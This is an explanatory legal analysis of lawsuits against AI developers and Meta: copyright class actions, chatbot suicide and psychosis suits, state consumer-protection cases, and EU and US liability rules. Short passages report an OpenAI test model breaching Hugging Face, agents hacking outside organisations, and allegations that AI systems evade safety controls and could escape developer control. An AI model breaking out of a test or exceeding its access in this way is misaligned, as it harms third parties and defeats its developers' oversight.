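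Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, although the alleged wrong was the same, because many of its files had only vague names, such as "math", and thousands were incomplete. The quality of a developer's records can therefore determine whether it faces a class. Alsup also refused to certify a class for printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, mainly because he had already found that copying to be fair use.

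Copyright law lets plaintiffs who registered their books in time choose statutory damages, a fixed range for each work, without proving any financial loss. An ordinary infringer owes $750 to $30,000 per work, a deliberate one up to $150,000, and one who reasonably believed the copying was lawful may owe as little as $200. The Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement* reports that Anthropic's lawyers argued these sums made individual suits worthwhile and a class unnecessary. Judge Alsup was right to be unconvinced, because the most common award is $750 and few lawyers would take on Anthropic for a share of that.

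The total for the 482,460 books eventually on the list depends almost entirely on the amount per book:

| Damages per book | Total |
| --- | --- |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for deliberate copying | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic didn't yet know how many books would be on the list. When it asked an appeals court to intervene, it warned of nearly seven million potential claimants, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). At $150,000 each, seven million books would have meant damages of more than $1 trillion. A jury would probably have chosen a much lower figure, but even $72 billion was more than five times the $13 billion Anthropic raised from investors that September. The company signed the outline of a settlement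 in August, less than six weeks after certification. The judges in *Castano* had feared this kind of pressure to settle, although here the plaintiffs had already won a ruling that the library of pirated books was unlawful.

The authors also had reasons to settle. The appeals court might have dissolved the class, and a jury might have awarded much less. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), dated July 20, notes that the payment is about four times the usual minimum. Rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the listed books, and only 350 had validly opted out. AP (2026) reported that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín signed the order because Alsup had retired.

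The first payments from Anthropic's copyright settlement, of $2,203.56 per book, began reaching authors and publishers in the week of November 23 (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). According to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, this is about 70% of each award, and the rest will follow after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. The company's IPO made that last payment, of $450 million, due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). The payment is less than 0.6% of the $81.3 billion the IPO raised.

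The authors gave up only their claims over past copying of the listed books. They can still sue if Claude reproduces their text, or over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Other developers face similar claims. White & Case's *The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up* (2025) counts around 47 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by the end of June 2025.

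### Which claims against AI developers fit a class

| Claim | What members share | What differs | Suited to a class? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying from pirate libraries | The downloads and the reason for them | Who owns each work | Yes, with good records |
| Privacy | The same setting or leak | What the leak exposed and to whom | Often |
| Subscription terms | The same price and sign-up page | Who noticed the terms | Often, unless the contract forbids it |
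| Sexualised images | The same image tool | Who is shown, and the harm to them | Uncertain |
| Suicide or psychosis | The model's design and what the developer knew | The conversations, medical history and cause | Rarely |
| Physical injury after bad advice | The model's design | What the user asked and did | Rarely |

A privacy class action would be strongest if a developer had exposed every user's chats through the same default setting, especially under a law that sets a fixed amount of damages per person. But in federal court, each class member must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses recover damages for the false label. A developer could likewise argue that a user whose exposed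 chat nobody opened has no claim for damages in federal court.

Subscription claims resemble the bank fee, because a misleading renewal page is the same for everyone and costs each customer little. The main obstacle is the contract. Since a 2011 ruling in favour of the phone company AT&T, businesses have generally been able to require customers to arbitrate individually and give up class actions. An arbitration clause wouldn't have stopped the authors in *Bartz*, because they sued over their books, not as customers.

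Suicide and psychosis claims have nearly all the problems that defeated the smokers' class. Smokers at least bought similar products, whereas a chatbot gives each user different answers, and the developer may change the model several times a year. Lawyers could instead ask for a class limited to a shared question, such as whether the developer knew that its chatbot encouraged delusions. The Fifth Circuit rejected that approach in *Castano*, but some other federal appeals courts are more willing to allow it. If such a class won, each family could use the finding in its own case, as the Florida smokers did.

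A class like Engle's would be harder to keep in state court today. Since 2005, federal law has let companies move most large class actions to federal court, but the law generally doesn't apply when the members and the company are all from the same state. Californians could therefore bring a class action against Anthropic or OpenAI in California's courts. They would still have to show that shared questions predominate over individual ones, because California's rule is similar to the federal one.

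## Injury and consumer-protection claims against AI developers

People who blame a chatbot for a death or a breakdown can rarely bring a class action, so they mostly sue individually. By late 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of these suits, as well as nine brought by American states. In November, four nonprofit groups asked a court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. No jury appears to have decided a chatbot injury case by early December, so judges' early rulings are the best evidence of what the claims are worth.

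| Claim | Leading case | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective design and failure to warn | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Judge let most claims proceed in 2025; settled |
| The same, against OpenAI | *Raine v. OpenAI* | Pending in San Francisco with many similar cases |
| Violence against someone else | *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Pending in the same group |
| Deceptive claims about safety | Suits by Florida and eight other states | Pending in nine state courts |
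| Catastrophic risk | *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* | No reported ruling |
| Damage by autonomous agents | One count in Iowa's suit against OpenAI | Pending |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founders back to Google.

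The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google remained a defendant partly because it had allegedly supplied a component of the product. A developer that rents its model to smaller companies could face the same argument.

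Conway's preliminary ruling, as a trial judge's decision, doesn't bind other courts, and it left open whether chatbot output is protected speech. Humanoid Liability, a website about injury claims, therefore overstates the ruling when it says that it established that chatbots are products and not protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Directory, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

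Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company blaming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Other families soon filed similar suits.

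The petition to combine these cases, included in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the features that the plaintiffs' lawyers consider defective: ChatGPT stores intimate details in its memory, imitates human empathy, affirms whatever the user feels, pushes to continue the conversation, and is available at any hour. OpenAI chose these features, so the families can argue that it could have chosen differently. Under California law, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

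To win a failure-to-warn claim, the families also have to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. Even if a teenager in crisis ignored a warning, his parents might act on it.

On February 3, 2026, a judge approved coordinating 12 cases, including *Raine*. Coordination is California's equivalent of sending federal cases to one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, and the Raines, who had sued first, presumably had the most to lose from a delay. By July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

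The newer cases are more varied. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes a father in Lebanon who is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of his 15-year-old son. Another family alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter, who had epilepsy, alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Google faces a suit over its Gemini chatbot and the death of a 36-year-old man.

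### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

American courts have long distinguished defective objects from bad ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after they relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled that product liability doesn't cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the facts. But it suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

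A suit over one dangerous answer about medication resembles the mushroom case. A suit over missing age checks, or over a system that continues a conversation when it should stop, is more like a suit over a faulty machine. This is why the families' lawyers write more about the system's memory and mannerisms than about particular sentences. OpenAI is also in a weaker position than the encyclopedia's publisher, because OpenAI trained the model that produced the answers, while the publisher hadn't written the book.

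Developers also argue that the First Amendment protects what their models write and their users' right to read it. OpenAI has evidently made this argument in a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, since a victim's widow has told the court that the company "can't hide behind the First Amendment" (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If courts accept that a model's output is speech, the usual exceptions to First Amendment protection may not help plaintiffs much. Incitement, for example, depends on the speaker's intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count.

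### Section 230

Section 230, which shields websites from most claims over users' posts, doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped create. ChatGPT composes its own sentences, so OpenAI probably can't claim that someone else wrote them. OpenAI can argue that its model learned from other people's text and responds to users' prompts, but that argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it writes its own message to comfort a teenager.

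OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defence in *Raine*. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had already rejected this defence for chatbots. The *Garcia* ruling doesn't support that, because Character.AI's request for dismissal relied on free speech instead. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers.

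Plaintiffs may be able to avoid Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed a user's speed, alleging that it had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it concerned the filter's design, not anything a user had posted.

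### Causation and the user's choice

OpenAI's formal answer to the Raines in November 2025 resembled the defenses tobacco companies have used. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, saying that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had other risk factors. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported that the company also blamed his misuse of the product.

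The older legal rule was that a suicide breaks the chain of causation, because the person chose to die. Courts now make exceptions, for example where the defendant's conduct produced an impulse that the person couldn't control. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots will probably try to fit that exception or argue that the developer had a duty to prevent self-harm.

A family that blames ChatGPT for a suicide needs evidence from the conversations, because some users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 100,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. This figure is rough because users aren't a random sample of the world's population.

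Families usually have that evidence, which is their largest advantage over smokers. A chat log preserves what the user wrote and how the model responded, while there was no record of what a smoker was thinking with each cigarette. The log can also help the company. OpenAI gave the court Adam's full transcripts under seal, evidently believing they support its account.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company therefore also can't easily argue that such conversations were unforeseeable.

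If a jury blames both sides, California reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of the fault, however large. A family with $10 million in damages would still receive $2 million if the jury put 80% of the fault on the user, as the New Jersey jury did with Rose Cipollone.

### What users agreed to

OpenAI's terms have limited its liability to $100 or the fees a user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. They have also banned using ChatGPT for self-harm, required parental permission for users under 18, and sent most disputes to arbitration. These terms may protect OpenAI much less against a bereaved parent's claim than against a customer's claim for a refund. California generally doesn't let a manufacturer disclaim strict liability for a consumer's physical injury, minors can cancel most contracts, and relatives who sue over their own loss often aren't bound by an agreement they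 never made.

Warnings have already helped OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist also hadn't believed the claim. OpenAI could cite the same warnings if it were sued by someone who followed bad medical advice from ChatGPT. But users who are told that a chatbot makes mistakes haven't been warned that it might deepen a delusion.

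### Victims who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man with paranoid beliefs, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT "validated and magnified" those beliefs, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. His estate has sued OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked for that case to wait for the state proceedings, but a judge refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

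The two suits are about the same conversations, but OpenAI has different defences in each. It can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT and accepted its terms. His mother did neither, so against her estate the company has to argue mainly that her son's crime was the real cause of her death.

People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime. In 1976 California's Supreme Court made an exception for therapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect anyone their patient seriously threatens. OpenAI will object that it has no comparable relationship with its users and doesn't read most of their conversations. In the Florida State University case, it told the court that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

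That defence is weaker if the company had already noticed the user. Edelson PC (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm, has filed seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before the attack but hadn't told the police.

In another case, a woman says that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. One of her claims in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which traditionally applies to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A temporary order like this decides very little about who will win, but it shows that a court can act before anyone proves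 a claim for damages.

### The states' suits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Within two weeks, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company. New York had served a subpoena for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A subpoena lets a state read a company's files before deciding whether to sue.

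On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states shared lawyers, who prepared the complaints, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in them. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that many of the claims resemble those the states had brought against Meta, which had recently agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety.

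The main accusation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it knew otherwise. As in other consumer-protection suits, the states generally don't have to prove that the product harmed a particular person. Section 230 is little help to OpenAI, because the company made these statements itself. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

OpenAI's better defence is that general assurances are only sales talk, or "puffery" in legal terms. No court can measure whether a product is "trustworthy". But a court could check other statements the states challenge, including the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of OpenAI's computing power to safety research. The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

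OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading" protections for young people and wants rules for the whole industry rather than just one company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI therefore doesn't yet face the nearly united front of states that cigarette makers faced in 1998, though the wider investigation could still produce one.

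Besides seeking money, Florida asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. A long court-imposed halt could cost OpenAI far more than a fine.

### The suit to stop advanced AI

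On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). They want a court order to stop further development, not compensation for an injury.

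The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they attack five practices:

- using AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
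- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, but a plaintiff normally has to name some other law that the practice breaks. A claim over hacking easily meets this requirement because hacking is already a crime, but a claim over developing superintelligence would have much more difficulty, since no statute clearly forbids it. The law also bans "unfair" practices, which is a vaguer test, and judges sometimes refuse to apply it to economic policy questions that they think legislators should decide.

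Standing, the right to bring the case, is another obstacle. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice, so fear of a future catastrophe isn't enough. In 2023, however, California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff time to fighting one of Aetna's policies. The nonprofits can try the same argument if AI developers' conduct forced them to divert resources, but money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

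A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as clean air. Private plaintiffs must show that it harmed them differently from the general public, which is difficult when the alleged danger is to all of humanity. Governments don't have to show this. Ten California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint for public nuisance, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019 after an appeals court upheld most of the ruling against them. An attorney general could therefore be a more dangerous plaintiff than the four nonprofits, even with the same evidence.

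Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence that AI systems evade safety controls credible but the existential claims speculative. A judge might well agree, and could then order specific precautions without halting development. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't allow damages, so the risk to investors here is lost business rather than a large award.

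By contrast, another suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### Harm by autonomous agents

Dangerous advice from a chatbot causes harm only if someone acts on it, but an autonomous agent can cause harm directly. In 2026 an OpenAI model that the company was testing breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident, and Iowa brought a separate count over how the company tests its agents. According to Bot Mutiny, the EU's AI Office also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents had hacked outside organisations.

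If a company sued over a breach like this, negligence would fit better than product liability, because the developer hadn't sold the model to anyone. The plaintiff would argue that the developer should have foreseen that a capable agent might get out of its test, that it took too few precautions, and that the breach cost money to investigate and repair.

Most of the defences in the suicide cases would not help a developer if its AI broke into a stranger's system during a test the developer ran itself. The developer would have no user to blame, its contract terms don't bind strangers, and Section 230 protects publishing, which does not include breaking in.

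Recovering damages would be harder, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak nearby. The plaintiff would therefore want to show that the agent had damaged its data or equipment. The federal anti-hacking law allows suits over losses of at least $5,000, but the access must be intentional, and the developer's staff may not have intended it.

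Some plaintiffs might argue for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule that applies to blasting with explosives. They wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would have to persuade a court that reasonable care can't make the activity safe. A developer's public warnings that it can't fully control its models would be useful evidence of this.

A developer is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the model. Air Canada tried a similar defence in 2024, after its website's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. A California law, in force from January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

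If one faulty agent broke into 2,000 companies in the same way and cost them an average of $500,000 each, the total would be $1 billion. Their claims would involve the same software, cause and evidence, so the companies could form a class much more easily than the families in the suicide cases.

### Laws that would change liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. The directive exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

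An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The directive covers lost or corrupted personal data and medically recognised psychological harm, the latter of which matters for claims involving delusions. Companies can't contract out of the directive, and it sets no cap on compensation.

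Developers will probably still face smaller awards in Europe than in the United States. European courts rarely use juries in civil cases, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business like Hugging Face would need another legal basis for a claim. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict that defence.

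US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective design or missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish enough about how those models work. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

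Since January 2026, a California law has required companies that run companion chatbots, which are designed for social relationships, to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. The $1,000 matters little to a family in a wrongful-death case, but the law gives their lawyers a written standard for judging the company's conduct.

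Federal law could override some of these state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year halt on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the larger threat to plaintiffs is a statute from Congress.

If Congress barred states from imposing "requirements" on AI developers, courts would have to decide whether an award of damages counts as a requirement, the question that split the Supreme Court in *Cipollone*. A clause expressly preserving injury claims would avoid much of that dispute, but developers would have good reason to lobby against it.

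## The social media cases and the tobacco comparison

The lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, give lawyers suing AI developers a more recent model than the cigarette cases. They are also the best evidence so far of how the tobacco strategy works against software. In 2026 juries and judges ruled against Meta over harm to young users and misuse of personal data, and in August the company agreed to pay nearly every American state.

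### Suing over the design

For decades, Section 230 defeated most suits over users' harmful posts. Plaintiffs avoided this defence by suing over features Meta had built itself, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, night-time notifications and weak age checks.

Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder after months of watching diet videos on Instagram. If her parents argue that Instagram should have removed the videos, they are treating it as a publisher, and Section 230 will probably block the claim. If they argue instead that it should have stopped sending her notifications at midnight, they are challenging the product's design, as the parents who sued over Snapchat's speed filter did.

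States could also sue over Meta's own assurances that its apps were safe, since users hadn't written them. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the state chose not to sue Meta as a publisher and instead targeted its conduct in "designing and maintaining its products". The New Mexico court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 doesn't bar that state's design claims either, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a* (2026).

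This theory's weakness is that design and content are hard to separate. An endless feed keeps people awake only if its content interests them, so the harm depends partly on what other users post. The US Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the distinction holds. This objection would help AI developers less, because their models also generate the content.

### The 2026 verdicts and orders

| Date | Decision-maker | Finding | Amount |
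| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 24 | New Mexico jury | Meta broke a consumer-protection law 75,000 times | $375 million |
| March 25 | Los Angeles jury | Meta and Google negligently harmed one young woman | $6 million |
| August 6 | New Mexico judge | Meta's products are a public nuisance | $567 million |
| October 21 | Another New Mexico judge, after a jury verdict | Meta misled Facebook users about privacy and other matters | $25 billion |

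The Los Angeles plaintiff was a 20-year-old who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and Meta appealed in July.

New Mexico's first case against Meta took two trials, one before a jury from February 2 to March 24 and one before the judge in May, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which came to $375 million. The judge then ordered Meta to pay $420 million for treating young people and $147 million for prevention, screening and other costs, according to Michigan Public's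 *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). This brought the total to $942 million, or about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta said it would appeal.

New Mexico's jury awarded the state over 60 times as much as the young woman's jury awarded her, partly because the state could count violations and didn't have to prove what had made any one person ill. The evidence was similar to that in the tobacco cases. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* (2026) describes how the state relied on internal documents and former employees to argue that Meta knew of dangers it was playing down in public.

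Since March the companies have settled most of the cases that were about to go to trial. All four defendants (Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube) settled with the school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, which has about 1,600 students. Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap followed days later. Cigarette makers refused to settle because they feared encouraging other smokers to sue. Social media companies had less reason to fear this because they already faced thousands of claims, which also meant another verdict against them could do more damage.

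Some remaining claims are very large. DeKalb County in Georgia is seeking up to $4.3 billion for future mental-health costs, or nearly $48,000 for each of its more than 90,000 students. No court has tested that figure. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* puts the next federal bellwether trial in February 2027.

### Meta's settlement with the states

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18. They sought design changes and roughly $200 billion in penalties (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas separately announced a deal worth more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Florida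 and New Mexico did not join the multistate settlement, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Only about $12.2 billion of the money is guaranteed. Most of that comes in ten instalments of about $1.17 billion, plus $75 million for the states' legal costs and $459 million for separate claims over Facebook users' data. A state gets its share of the other $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar limits on teenagers' use, and if any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the states comparable payments. Meta keeps the share of any state for which these conditions haven't been met within ten years.

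Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18:

- They can spend two hours a day on the apps, unless a parent allows more. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
- They can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging and settings, unless a parent agrees.
- Meta will mute most notifications overnight and during school hours.
- It will hide like counts by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
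- It will offer a chronological feed as an alternative to the personalised one.

If the competitors join, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also introduce better age checks within a year and pay for an independent auditor. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that Meta doesn't have to remove infinite scroll.

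Calvert notes a complaint that some of these changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature required them. A company can agree to restrictions that a state couldn't impose by law, so attorneys general may be able to regulate chatbots through settlements even if Congress does nothing.

The states gave up their consumer-protection and children's privacy claims over the conduct they had alleged, including claims they didn't yet know about. Individuals and shareholders kept their claims, as did school districts, cities and tribes that were already suing. In this respect the deal closely follows the 1998 tobacco settlement, which also let injured people sue. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from such suits and predicted that it wouldn't work.

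Meta expected to record an expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the present value of the guaranteed payments, which is about $10.2 billion at a discount rate of 5% a year, so the company apparently planned to record nearly all of them at once. Philip Morris, by contrast, could spread its cost over decades because its payments depended on future cigarette sales.

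### Whether Meta got off cheaply

Galloway (2026), in *Little Tobacco Moment*, calls Meta's settlement a "speeding ticket". Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025 and an operating margin of 41%. If it pays the full $17.1 billion over ten years, the yearly cost will be under 1% of its 2025 revenue and about 2% of its operating profit that year. The headline of Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) makes the same point. The states must also classify at least half of the payments as restitution or remediation, which companies can generally deduct. This could save Meta roughly $1.3 billion in federal tax on the guaranteed part of the settlement.

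Galloway also notes that Meta's shares rose 1% on the news. The company was worth about $1.4 trillion, so shareholders gained about $14 billion, and he concludes that the settlements paid for themselves. Techopedia, citing Reuters, puts the rise at 2.3%.

He is right that Meta can easily afford the money, but the rise in its share price doesn't show that the settlement cost the company nothing. Investors had already allowed for some loss, and the shares rose because the terms were better than they had feared. Whether the price was fair depends on the states' chance of winning. If they had a 6% chance of winning $200 billion and would otherwise have got nothing, $12 billion was about right. If they had a 30% chance, they settled for a fifth of what their claims were worth.

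Juvaria Shahid, a legal fellow at the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, rejects the tobacco comparison as "inapt" in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (2026). She argues that cigarettes, unlike Meta's algorithms, don't collect data about their users or adapt to them. She also criticises the settlement for leaving teenagers to choose the chronological feed and turn off autoplay themselves, since most people keep default settings.

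Her argument doesn't suggest that software companies should owe less than cigarette makers. The maker of a product that adapts to each user may be able to see who is in trouble, and that makes a failure to act harder to excuse. This applies at least as much to the maker of a chatbot that remembers months of conversation.

### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

New Mexico's second case concerned Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. A jury found that Meta had misled users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters, and counted 43,899,720 violations. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was about $219 billion. The state asked for $40 billion, and Judge Francis Mathew ordered $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), the amount grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, which adds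 $3.75 billion in the first year.

New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the jury found about 20 violations per resident. In August, 48 other jurisdictions had accepted a combined $459 million for similar claims.

Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction of the penalty on appeal, according to legal experts quoted in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). Before the ruling, Meta argued that such a penalty would trample on "a host of constitutional protections" (MediaPost, *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine*, 2026). Its best argument is probably the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, which the Supreme Court applied to the states in 2019. A fine violates the ban if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence. Meta can point out that the Federal Trade Commission accepted $5 billion in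 2019 for related privacy violations nationwide.

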